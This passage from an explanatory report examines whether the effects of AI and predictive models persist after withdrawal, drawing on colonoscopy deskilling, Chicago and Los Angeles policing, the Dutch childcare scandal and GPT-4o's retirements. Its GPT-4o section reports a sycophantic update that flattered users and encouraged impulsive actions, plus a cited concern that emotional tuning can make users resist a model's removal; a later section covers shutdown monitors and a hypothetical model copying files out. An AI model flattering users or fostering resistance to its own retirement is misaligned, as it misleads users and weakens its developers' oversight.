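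The researchers also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people and the authority they consulted. Opinions on four contested topics converged near one extreme or the other. Since one language model played every part and received no new evidence, the convergence may partly reflect that model's tendencies.

Their real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured the diversity of users' messages by how closely related the moral, political and religious concepts in them were. On their main measure, diversity turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a newer GPT version. Over the whole year, however, it fell in GPT-4 conversations and rose in GPT-3.5 ones.

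The timing is suggestive because most other influences change gradually, but there were only three dates, and anything else that changed on them could produce the same pattern. To check whether individual users had changed, Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1 per cent. All six measures pointed towards less diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not (*p* = 0.07). The researchers call the evidence early-stage and say they do not know why the drops occurred.

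Even if the updates do affect users, that would not establish the full loop, because a new version's writing style could lead users to ask a narrower range of questions whether or not the version learned from earlier users' beliefs. People's messages to a chatbot are also an imperfect guide to what they think. A stronger test would randomly assign users to versions that differ only in whether their training included recent human data. Researchers could then return some users to the older version to see whether their diversity recovered.

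### What makes the damage recoverable

Dated archives let a developer use data from before a model's release. They are most useful when the facts change slowly, as with spelling, and less useful in a hospital whose treatments have improved since. Early data can also be unsound. For example, crime records from before predictive policing already reflected where officers had chosen to patrol.

For newer data, it helps to know which outputs influenced which outcomes. Taori and Hashimoto report that Google researchers watermarked machine translations so they could avoid training on them. In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems track every patient affected by a prediction. Developers can use such a record to find the doubtful cases, but not to learn what would have happened to those patients without the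 model. Doctors also combine a score with their own judgement, so they may not know how much the score influenced them.

A holdout group supplies outcomes that the earlier model hasn't shaped. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) propose withholding risk scores from some patients' doctors and retraining the model only on those patients' data. The patients can still receive any treatment. Choosing them at random gives the most representative data. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices better, but volunteers may differ from other patients. Chislett and colleagues doubt that even consent would justify serious harm.

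A holdout group does the most harm where the data need the most correction. In the blood-result example, the flag saves 20 of every 100 patients, so withholding it from 100 patients would lead to about 20 more deaths. If the flag saved only one in 100, a holdout group would do far less harm, but the records would also need much less correction.

A hospital that never kept a holdout group can start one years later and still learn patients' risk under current care when the score isn't used. A group of writers unaffected by language models is harder to find, because people who never use one still read text that others wrote with one.

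## Can people go back to working without the model?

A hospital that switches a model off needs staff who can still do the work without it. If they have lost the skill, or never learned it, clean data and the old software will not restore the care the hospital gave before. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics now use software that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

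### Fewer growths found in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. For a trial, the centres then switched it on or off by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared roughly three months before the introduction with three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

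| Period | Software | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | none | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 10.5). The last row is puzzling because doctors using the software found no more than they had before it arrived. An earlier trial had found that the software raises detection by about a fifth, which would have taken the rate from 28.4 per cent to about 34 per cent. Doctors may have become less attentive even when using the software, but a change in patients or working conditions could also have lowered detection both with and without it.

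Conditions at the centres changed when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The suspension freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel.

The later patients were also slightly younger, which tends to lower detection, and more often men, which tends to raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37 per cent of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that it is unclear whether the trial had randomised all the later patients examined without AI. Budzyń and colleagues describe their work as hypothesis-generating.

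If the effect is real, lack of practice is an unlikely cause. Nearly half of the later procedures were unaided, and the number of unaided procedures had fallen by less than a fifth. Instead, the doctors may have got used to the software directing their attention. In an experiment that Budzyń and colleagues cite, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when similar software was on. A habit like that could form in weeks and might disappear just as quickly.

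Doctors may also have shifted their effort to other parts of the job. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this skill reallocation. They suggest that doctors with reliable software might spend less time scanning each frame and more time exposing hidden parts of the bowel. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, which fits this idea, but these growths were too rare for the comparison to be strong evidence.

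A researcher who saw only the study's later period would conclude that the software had improved detection from 22.4 to 25.3 per cent. But if exposure to the software had lowered unaided detection, part of that difference would come from the comparison group getting worse. Withholding a model from some patients is therefore not enough to create a reliable holdout group if their doctors use it on other days.

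### Norwegian doctors after the software was removed

The Polish doctors never stopped using the software, so the study cannot show how they would have performed after a rollback. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested this in Norway in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after its removal. The Norwegian study measured the share of procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

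| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group showed a significant change between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the interval for the last phase runs from about 23 to 31 per cent. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one, in relative terms, would have taken them to about 22 per cent. That is just below the interval, so the trial is evidence against a loss that large, but it does not rule out a smaller one.

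Most of the improvement that the less experienced doctors appear to have kept comes from a change in who did the procedures. Three of the doctors with the lowest detection rates did only 14 to 25 procedures each in the last phase. Even if all seven had gone back to their original rates, this change would have raised the group's detection rate to 35.8 per cent. The less experienced doctors were also still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

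Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once the software is gone, which would make it a lag. But their trial did not measure unaided work during the middle phase, so the doctors may have lost skill and recovered it, or never lost any. It is quite plausible that the experienced group never lost any, since their detection did not improve with the software and they may have largely ignored it. Procedures in the last phase also took place on average about four months after those in the middle phase, long enough for a brief dip in skill to pass largely unnoticed.

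Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection held steady after the software was introduced. Ordinary learning could have masked a decline there too. Overall, the evidence for lasting skill loss in colonoscopy is weak and scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on unaided performance after exposure to AI only in the Polish study.

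### Skills that fade and skills that never form

Even brief use of an AI assistant can make people do worse without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised experiments on arithmetic and reading comprehension with 1,222 participants. Those who lost access to an AI assistant after 10 to 15 minutes did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had it. People don't forget arithmetic in 15 minutes, so the drop probably reflects reduced effort or a change in expectations. An employer who withdrew an assistant might see the same drop on the first day, even if everyone's skills were intact.

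Over longer periods, people may miss practice that would have improved their skills. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a study in which people solving logic puzzles chose whether to ask for AI help. In a later round without AI, those who had used it solved 3.42 items a minute, against 3.86 for those who had not. People who ask for help may be weaker to begin with, so this comparison is less convincing than a randomised one. But the non-users had improved substantially since the first round, so at least some of the gap could come from learning that the AI users missed. The users' performance with AI was also higher than their later unaided performance, by 0.22 items a minute on average, so a manager who relied on it to plan a rollback could overestimate how well people would work without the model.

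Some skills fade much faster than others. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) fitted forgetting rates to data from four fields and found that they differed by a factor of about 25, with flying skills fading slowly and exam knowledge quickly. The rates are rough guesses at best, because each comes from a single observed decline, and the paper attributes all of the decline in the Polish result to forgetting.

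*AI as Teammate* (2026), a conceptual paper about medical training, argues that lost skill is in principle the most straightforward damage to repair, because the remedy is to restore the practice that AI displaced. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes this from "never-skilling", in which AI displaces the work that would have taught a person the skill. A person who never had the skill needs full training rather than a refresher, and someone has to be able to provide that training.

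Staff turnover can erode a hospital's ability to work without a model, even if no doctor forgets anything. Suppose a tenth of the doctors leave each year, and their replacements learn the job only with the model. After seven years, fewer than half of the doctors will have ever done the work unaided. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with AI switched off, and separate checks of how well staff perform with and without it.

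### Why traders might not go back

If unaided skill declines while everyone relies on a model, returning to the old way of working becomes less attractive. In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, Meng and Chen build this into a theory of financial markets. Each investment firm chooses between AI and human judgement for valuing an asset. If *φ* is the share of firms using AI, an equilibrium satisfies

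*φ* = *G*(Δ*U*(*φ*))

Here Δ*U* is what a firm gains by using AI instead of human judgement, and *G* gives the share of firms whose switching cost is below that gain.

The gain from adopting AI rises as more firms adopt it, for three reasons. AI forecasts become partly self-fulfilling when many firms trade on them. Managers who differ from their peers and do badly risk dismissal. Trading on AI signals also becomes cheaper as more firms do it.

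These effects make adoption jump. At low career pressure, a few firms with low switching costs use AI, and the rest find it not quite worthwhile. As the pressure rises, more firms switch, and each switch makes AI slightly more attractive to the others. At first this persuades hardly any of them, but at a critical pressure, *c*\*, each switch prompts enough further switches that adoption continues until most firms use AI.

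While firms rely on AI, their human judgement gets worse. Meng and Chen represent this by letting the variance of the errors in human judgement grow:

*σ*²(*t* + 1) = *σ*²(*t*)(1 + *κd*)

The rate of skill loss is *κ*, and *d* is the firm's reliance on AI, from 0 to 1. When career pressure later eases, firms compare AI with human judgement, which has worsened since they gave it up. The pressure must therefore fall to *c*\*\*, below the level at which they switched to AI, before they go back.

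A simplified example shows what determines the gap. Suppose human judgement is initially worth 10 to a firm and AI is worth 7, while career pressure adds *c* to the value of AI. If all firms are alike and always switch together to whichever option is worth more, they adopt AI when *c* exceeds 3. From then on, human judgement loses a fixed percentage of its value each year.

| Years relying on AI | Pressure at which firms return, 2% lost a year | Pressure at which firms return, 4% lost a year |
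|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| 20 | −0.3 | −2.6 |

The gap widens the faster staff lose their skills and the longer they rely on AI, because both reduce the value of working without it. Where the figure is negative, removing all career pressure isn't enough, and a regulator would have to pay firms to stop using AI or penalise them for continuing. The example keeps the value of AI at 7. If that value rose above 10, firms would keep using AI even if their staff had forgotten nothing, so they would not be trapped.

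### Is skill loss necessary for hysteresis?

According to Meng and Chen's impossibility theorem, adoption reverses at the same point where it began unless some accumulated state makes the alternative worse. The theorem covers static models in which AI signals are correlated, trades move prices, prices feed back into the asset's value, and adoption by some firms encourages others to adopt. Lost skill is only one such state. Reorganising a firm could have the same effect, and changing balance sheets could too in models outside this class.

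The theorem is hard to reconcile with another of their results, which shows that at intermediate levels of encouragement between firms, the equation for *φ* can have two stable solutions under the same conditions, one with low adoption and one with high. A market that starts near either solution should stay there. This is hysteresis as defined here, even though no trader's skill has changed. As with the threshold shop's forecast, the current choices can act as the memory.

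The theorem avoids this only if a rule selects one solution for each set of conditions, regardless of what happened before. The claim that skill loss makes it harder to go back to working without the model is therefore better supported than the claim that going back would be easy if people kept their skills.

Whether the damage lasts depends on an assumption about recovery. In the equation above, a firm that stops using AI (*d* = 0) keeps its degraded judgement for ever. But Meng and Chen derive that equation from a fuller one, in which *τ* = 1/*σ*² is the precision of human judgement:

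*τ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*)*τ*(*t*) + *n*(1 − *d*)*s*

A share *δ* of precision fades each period, while practice adds *n*(1 − *d*) new observations, each with precision *s*. In this version, a firm that returns to full practice eventually regains all its precision, but recovery is slow. With 4 per cent fading each year, ten years of complete reliance leave 66 per cent of the original precision, and ten years of full practice then raise it only to 78 per cent. The loss becomes lasting if firms never resume practice because their judgement has become too poor to be worth using. A rule requiring enough unaided work could then allow them to recover.

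In Meng and Chen's simulation, moving to AI takes about 8 years and moving back takes more than 15. These figures depend heavily on the assumed rate of skill loss, *κ*, which is set at 0.02 per trading day. At that rate, a firm relying wholly on AI would lose half its precision in about seven weeks, which seems much too fast for experienced analysts.

The paper's data do not help set the rate. Meng and Chen used the reported shareholdings of 10,957 American investment managers and found that average similarity between large managers' portfolios rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in the years to 2022. More similar portfolios are consistent with more firms using similar models, but shareholdings do not measure anyone's skill. Meng and Chen acknowledge that firms may have chosen to direct their attention elsewhere. To distinguish this from lost skill, they suggest studying interruptions in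 AI access to measure how quickly human forecasts regain accuracy.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

One such interruption began on 31 March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority unexpectedly restricted ChatGPT over privacy concerns. OpenAI blocked Italian users until 28 April. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts covering the same companies. The Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban, and the drop was larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI-written text. Forecasts also became less accurate, and the gap between buying and selling prices for shares widened, a sign of a less efficient market.

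Because the ban was sudden and had nothing to do with the companies' performance, this is good evidence that some analysts had come to depend on ChatGPT in their daily work. It is much weaker evidence that they had lost any skill, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT only four months earlier and they had managed without it until then.

Analysts' output during the ban should be compared with their output before ChatGPT existed. Suppose an analyst used to issue 10 forecasts a month and issued 12 with ChatGPT. A fall to 10 during the ban would mean only that the analyst had lost the tool's benefit. A fall to 8 would suggest that returning to the old way of working had become harder, though the disruption of a sudden change could also explain it. Only an outage lasting many months would show whether the analyst got back to 10.

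The four-week ban on ChatGPT was too short for people to adapt, and they widely expected the service to return. Analysts could postpone some work until it did, and their employers had little reason to retrain anyone or hire more staff. A permanent withdrawal might do less harm per month than the ban did, because people would adapt. It might also do more, if postponed work could no longer wait.

An earlier version of the study, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), describes research by Kreitmeir and Raschky on Italian programmers, whose output dropped when the ban began and recovered after a few days. Many of the programmers may have gone back to ChatGPT rather than to unaided work, because searches for tools that disguise a user's location rose at the same time.

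## What was left behind when organisations withdrew their systems?

Police in Chicago and Los Angeles, the Dutch tax authority and OpenAI have each permanently withdrawn a system, whereas Italy's restriction on ChatGPT was temporary. Stopping a model ends its outputs, but bringing people, records and institutions back to roughly where they would have been without it takes separate work and is sometimes impossible.

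### Chicago's risk scores

In 2012 the Chicago Police Department began using models to predict who would shoot someone, or be shot, in the next 18 months. It called the first five versions the Strategic Subject List and the sixth the Crime and Victimization Risk Model. The department shut the programme down on 1 November 2019. Less than three months later, the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) described the programme's flaws and the problems that still had to be resolved.

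Each calculation gave a score to everyone whom Chicago police had arrested in the previous four years, whether or not they had a history of violence. In July 2018, 399,412 people had a score. Only people with an arrest had an identification number in the department's records, so a gunshot victim who had never been arrested could not have a score, though a speeding driver could.

The model's inputs included how often a person had been the victim of a shooting or serious assault. Several other inputs came from arrests, which counted the same whether or not they led to a conviction. The Inspector General pointed out that separating arrests with convictions from those without would have lowered or removed some people's scores. The department also used the scores to help choose people for "custom notifications", which were meant to connect them with social services. Someone who had received a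 notification could face harsher charges after a later arrest. An arrest without a conviction could therefore raise a person's score, and the higher score could lead to harsher charges the next time they were arrested.

There is some evidence that being on the list led to arrests. *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated a 2013 pilot in which the list held 426 people. They were about as likely as similar people not on the list to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting. The paper suggests that officers may have used the list to find suspects. The comparison was not randomised, so the two groups may also have differed in ways that the researchers could not measure.

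The pilot tested the first version. By the time the RAND Corporation published the evaluation, the department was using the fifth version. Nobody evaluated versions two to five.

An unnecessary arrest stays on file after the model is withdrawn. Suppose that each arrest on someone's record draws enough extra police attention to cause another 0.3 arrests on average. One unnecessary arrest then leads to 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4, arrests in total. The effect is a lag, because it dies out. If each arrest caused one or more others, the effect would not die out by itself. Withdrawing the scores should reduce the number of further arrests each arrest causes, but not to zero, because officers can still read a person's arrest history. To estimate that number, researchers would need to compare people with similar conduct but different scores.

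Officers were already using out-of-date scores before police withdrew the Strategic Subject List. Nobody updated the list between August 2016 and January 2019, so people who had stayed out of trouble for more than two years still had their old scores.

From March 2015, officers also wrote scores into the narrative sections of arrest reports. Deleting the scores from a database would not remove them from these reports, which any outside agency with access could read. The department had also shared the scores with the county sheriff, and some had gone to the mayor's office and the county prosecutor, although senior staff told the Inspector General that no outside agency had access to them. Nobody had given these agencies guidelines for using the scores or monitored what they did with them.

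Mistaken beliefs about the scores could also outlast the system. About 16 per cent of the people with a score were confirmed gang members, but one district commander put the figure at about 95 per cent, and an intelligence officer thought everyone with a score was a gang member. An officer who remembers that someone "had a score" may keep treating that person as a gang member.

The Inspector General therefore divided decommissioning into several tasks. The department had to delete the scores, rewrite the orders that mentioned them, tell staff that the models were no longer in use, and cut off outside agencies' direct and indirect access. It also had to check whether officers' other methods of identifying people at risk had any basis in evidence. The notification programme continued with referrals from other sources, and the people referred could still face harsher charges.

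The Inspector General's office put the federal grants for the models at $3.8 million, less than $10 for each person who had a score in 2018. The advisory did not recommend compensating people whose scores had counted arrests without convictions, so those people were left with any harm the scores had done.

### Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Police Department used both PredPol and a programme called LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration), which targeted people as well as places. According to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), analysts originally gave a person five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, a past arrest with a handgun, and a violent crime on their record. They added one point for each "quality police contact" in the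 previous two years. The 12 people with the most points in each area went on a list of "chronic offenders", and officers received bulletins about them.

This could create a feedback loop, because the bulletins encouraged officers to seek people out and a contact could add a point. But a contact was supposed to count only if the incident behind it involved a gun, and most of the people listed had few or no contacts with police. Officers often reported looking for someone and not finding them. The review is therefore weak evidence for a strong loop, although its data on what officers did were poor.

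The department stopped issuing the lists and using the offender database in August 2018, but the public did not find out until the following March, according to a news story carried by Government Technology. In April 2019, Chief Michel Moore said that officers would go back to older methods, such as tracking parolees and people recently released from jail (Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools*). Being on parole had been worth five points on the list, so the older methods would lead officers to some of the same people. The department had an older method to return to, but an organisation may not have that option once its staff have lost the skill.

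PredPol stayed in use for another year. One police commissioner asked why the department could not suspend it during the review, and Moore replied that this would put officers at a disadvantage. When the department dropped PredPol in 2020, Moore cited its projected cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars and the pandemic's squeeze on budgets. The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* reports that campaigners credited their own protests.

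The department and its critics also disagree about what replaced the two programmes. The department said that analysing crime data was sound and that the problems came from doing it inconsistently. It planned narrower rules for selecting people, an appeals process, and "precision policing", which combines crime analysis with neighbourhood engagement. Moore also wanted to drop terms such as "anchor points", LASER's name for places linked to crime, because they undermined residents' dignity.

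Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a campaign group, told the commissioners that the department kept launching, scrapping and reworking controversial programmes. The coalition later published internal documents, and Inverse's *LAPD's new data-driven policing is just as racist as its old ways* concluded from them that the department's plans for a replacement had largely the same flaws. Bhuiyan (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *LAPD Ended Predictive Policing Programs amid Public Outcry*.

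The critics are right that the department kept the idea of targeting places, since Moore had told the commissioners that he wanted to keep analysing hotspots. If the new analysis used records that the old patrols had helped create, the new maps could resemble the old ones. But the department changed more than the name when it ended the bulletins, because officers no longer received a ranked list of people to look for. Neither the department's plans nor the new programme's name shows whether residents of the old LASER zones met the police any less often.

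MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime* reports that the department's figures on how long officers spent in the targeted areas were too vague to show the effect of any single programme. One critic added that the review had not counted the harm to the people and neighbourhoods targeted. An organisation that cannot measure a system's effects while it is running is unlikely to find out later whether those effects have gone.

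LASER's ranking of people offers one possible test. From 2017, each area also had to name five to ten "back-ups", who had slightly fewer points than the 12 people on the list. Researchers could compare how often police stopped each group before and after August 2018. If police had stopped the listed people more often and the gap then closed, the list's effect was a lag. If the gap stayed open, officers might have been remembering names or using records from the earlier stops. The lists covered only 192 people (12 in each of 16 areas), so the test could detect only a large difference.

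### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

Dutch parents can claim a benefit that covers most of the cost of childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance and can reclaim it later. From 2013 the authority used a risk classification model to choose which claims its staff should check. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model learned from past cases and treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. An official reviewed each high-risk claim without knowing why the model had flagged it.

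The model influenced who was checked, but separate rules set how much a mistake would cost. Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000, the benefit covers 90 per cent, and a parent can prove payments of only €9,900. A proportionate rule would reclaim €90, but the authority's all-or-nothing rule reclaimed the whole €9,000, 100 times as much. If the model doubled the parent's chance of a check from 5 to 10 per cent, the expected cost of this mistake under the authority's rule rose from €450 to €900.

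The authority also found many families without using the model. In 2014, for example, its fraud team stopped the benefits of about 300 families because they all used the same childminding agency. Removing the model would not have protected these parents, and a fair model combined with the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined people over small errors. Still, because the model used nationality as a risk factor, the rule fell more often on people without Dutch citizenship, and the Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory.

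The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years before reversing its position in October 2019. The tax authority had stopped using the model by the end of 2020. Neither change returned any money to parents, some of whom had by then lost jobs, homes or relationships.

The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. It had already promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and later also paid off many of their debts. By 2022 it expected the whole repair operation to cost taxpayers more than €5 billion, and later estimates were higher. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents and was still working through claims. The minimum payment for 40,000 parents comes to €1.2 billion, so most of the expected cost was for further damages, debts, help for children and assessing each case.

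Money can replace a wrongly reclaimed benefit almost exactly, but it cannot restore a marriage or the years someone spent in debt. These losses are irreversible in a stronger sense than the one used here, because no action can undo them.

### Two withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a language model, in May 2024 and made it the default in ChatGPT. In April 2025 the company released an update that made the model sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

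The update had come partly from a feedback loop. OpenAI trains its models to produce responses that score well on several measures, and this time it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer to hear they are right, so the new measure probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI then tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, but this trial also measured approval and so was unlikely to catch the problem. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

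As a rollback of software, this worked. OpenAI had kept the earlier version, and users had it back within a week.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company brought the old model back as an option for paying users. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from nine days that month. About 27 per cent expressed an attachment to the model, for example as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work. Some users had spent a long time learning how to phrase requests to it and had built their working routines around its answers.

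The posts came from only 381 accounts, all of which had chosen to use the hashtag, so the percentages show what protesters cared about rather than how common attachment was among users. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes similar expressions of loss in Japanese and English, but also complaints only about performance.

GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days when OpenAI withdrew it in August, while the sycophantic update withdrawn in April had lasted about five. Habits, attachments and working routines accumulate with use, and five days leave little time for that. But many people disliked the update and some loved GPT-4o, so comparing the two withdrawals can't isolate the effect of duration.

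When OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, it reported that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, so most people had either adapted during the extra six months or never minded much. The figure understates how many cared, because free users could not choose the model and paying users had to select it in place of the default. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag of the campaign to save GPT-4o, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were trying to build their own versions just before the retirement. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 量子位, reported that the campaign was still going in October, when one supporter had just proposed that OpenAI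 release the model's parameters so that others could run it.

The withdrawal took much longer outside ChatGPT. GPT-4o remained available through the API, a separate service that gives software developers access to OpenAI's models. The dates below come from Wu, 量子位, OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

| Date | What OpenAI withdrew or planned to withdraw | What remained |
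|---|---|---|
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o in ordinary ChatGPT conversations | API access, and custom versions of ChatGPT for business and education customers |
| 17 February 2026 | The latest ChatGPT version of GPT-4o in the API | Older dated versions, up to November 2024 |
| 3 April 2026 | GPT-4o in those custom versions | Dated versions in the API |
| 23 October 2026 | The oldest dated version in the API | Later dated versions |
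| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o in the API | Old conversations, which newer models continue |

The version of GPT-4o that people had been talking to in 2025 was among the first to be withdrawn, and Wu notes that OpenAI never published a dated copy of it. Older versions stayed in the API longest. A developer who switched to one of them in March 2026 would have been using a model called GPT-4o, but not the version that the protesters missed.

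OpenAI wrote that complaints from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth and style had directly shaped the later models GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A preference that people had formed while using GPT-4o thus became a design goal for its successors. Users who switched without protest may have done so partly because the newer models had become more like GPT-4o.

Companies may also find it harder to withdraw a model that people are attached to, even when they have good reason to. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher who saw the *Keep4o* users' resistance as a safety concern in itself, warning that a model tuned to respond to emotions can lead people to oppose its removal. The August reinstatement fits this concern, because protest brought the model back. It also fits a simpler explanation, that OpenAI gave paying customers no time to change how they worked. The second withdrawal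 came with two weeks' notice and months of overlap, and OpenAI did not reverse it.

### A stop that takes 35 seconds

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement about how it controls its most advanced models. OpenAI said it can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, this applies to research jobs, which run without internet access and stop automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

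Stopping a model quickly is valuable when harm continues only while the model is running. If a model were copying one confidential file a second to an outside computer, stopping it after 35 seconds would limit the loss to 35 files, compared with 86,400 after a day, but would not recover the files already copied.

The figure also covers only the time after someone gives the order. In April 2025 the company completely removed the sycophantic update about five days after starting to release it, and the removal itself took only one of those days. With a 35-second switch, users would still have had the update for about four days while the company noticed the problem and decided what to do. In Chicago, the scores would still have been in the arrest reports even if the department had switched off the calculation instantly.

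An organisation has to know whom its system affected before it can undo the effects. Chicago could in principle search its reports for scores, and the Dutch government could look for parents in its payment records, though it needed years to assess those parents. OpenAI would find it harder to identify any users who quit a job or stopped a treatment because ChatGPT had encouraged them, since the consequences happened outside its systems. After the April rollback, it announced improvements to testing, approval and communication for future releases, but none involved finding people who had already acted on the updated model's advice.

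## How should the risk of irreversible effects change decisions to deploy?

Withdrawing a model can leave much of its damage in place, so before deploying one, an organisation should work out how it would undo the effects. If undoing them would be easy, it can deploy the model and observe the results. If not, it may do better to wait or to start with a small trial.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose a city is considering a model that chooses which benefit claims to check. The model will save €10 million in its first year. If it proves harmless, which has a probability of 0.7, it will bring a further €20 million after that. If it proves harmful, the city will lose €40 million. These figures ignore interest.

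If the city can undo all the effects without loss once it learns the answer, deploying now is worth 10 + 0.7 × 20 = 24. If the effects are permanent, the city also risks the loss, and deploying now is worth 24 − 0.3 × 40 = 12. Waiting a year gives up the first 10. If the answer arrives in the meantime, the city deploys the model only if it is harmless, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 20 = 14.

| Choice | Effects are free to undo | Effects are permanent |
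|---|---|---|
| Deploy fully now | 24 | 12 |
| Wait a year, and the answer arrives anyway | 14 | 14 |
| Wait a year, and learn nothing | 2 | 2 |
| Run a pilot at a tenth of the scale that reveals the answer | 15 | 13.8 |

Between the two extremes, undoing the effects has some cost *c*, and deploying now is worth 24 − 0.3*c*. Waiting for the answer is better once *c* exceeds about 33.

Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* for decisions such as whether to develop wild land, and Claude Henry published a similar one the same year. Economists call the benefit quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the example it is 12, because waiting is worth 14 with an answer and 2 without one.

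Under a conventional appraisal, the city would approve the model because deploying now yields a gain of 12 over never deploying. Under the corrected rule in *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013), the city should deploy now only if that gain exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to deploy later without new information. Here those values are 12 and 2, which total 14, so the city should wait.

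The argument still allows some irreversible steps. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) stress in *Quasi-Option Value* that irreversibility only reduces the benefits, which the decision-maker still has to weigh against the costs. If the first year's saving were 13 instead of 10, the city should deploy at once, even though it could never undo the effects.

The cost of undoing measures several kinds of persistence on the same scale. For a lag, it is the harm that continues while the effect fades. For hysteresis, it is the cost of the larger push needed to get back. An irreversible effect may still have a cost of undoing if something other than changing the model would reverse it, such as the promotion that brought back the bread customers. In the example, each reduction of 10 in the cost of undoing makes immediate deployment worth 3 more, so a city that intends to deploy should be willing to pay up to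 3 in advance for a safeguard that lowers the cost by 10.

### How much use does it take to find out?

Waiting is far less attractive if the city can learn the answer only by using the model. After a year of waiting, it would know no more than before, and deploying then would be worth 2. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning, and their example is drilling exploratory wells to find out whether an offshore site holds oil. In independent learning, information arrives without the project, as when biologists study the medicinal value of a region's plants without anyone building there. Fisher and Hanemann thought that independent learning was often the more relevant case for environmental harm.

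They also pointed out that dependent learning may require only a little use. A pilot at a tenth of the scale saves 1 in the first year and risks a permanent loss of 4. If it reliably reveals whether the model is harmful, it is worth 1 + 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 4 = 13.8, which is better than deploying fully now and almost as good as finding out without deploying.

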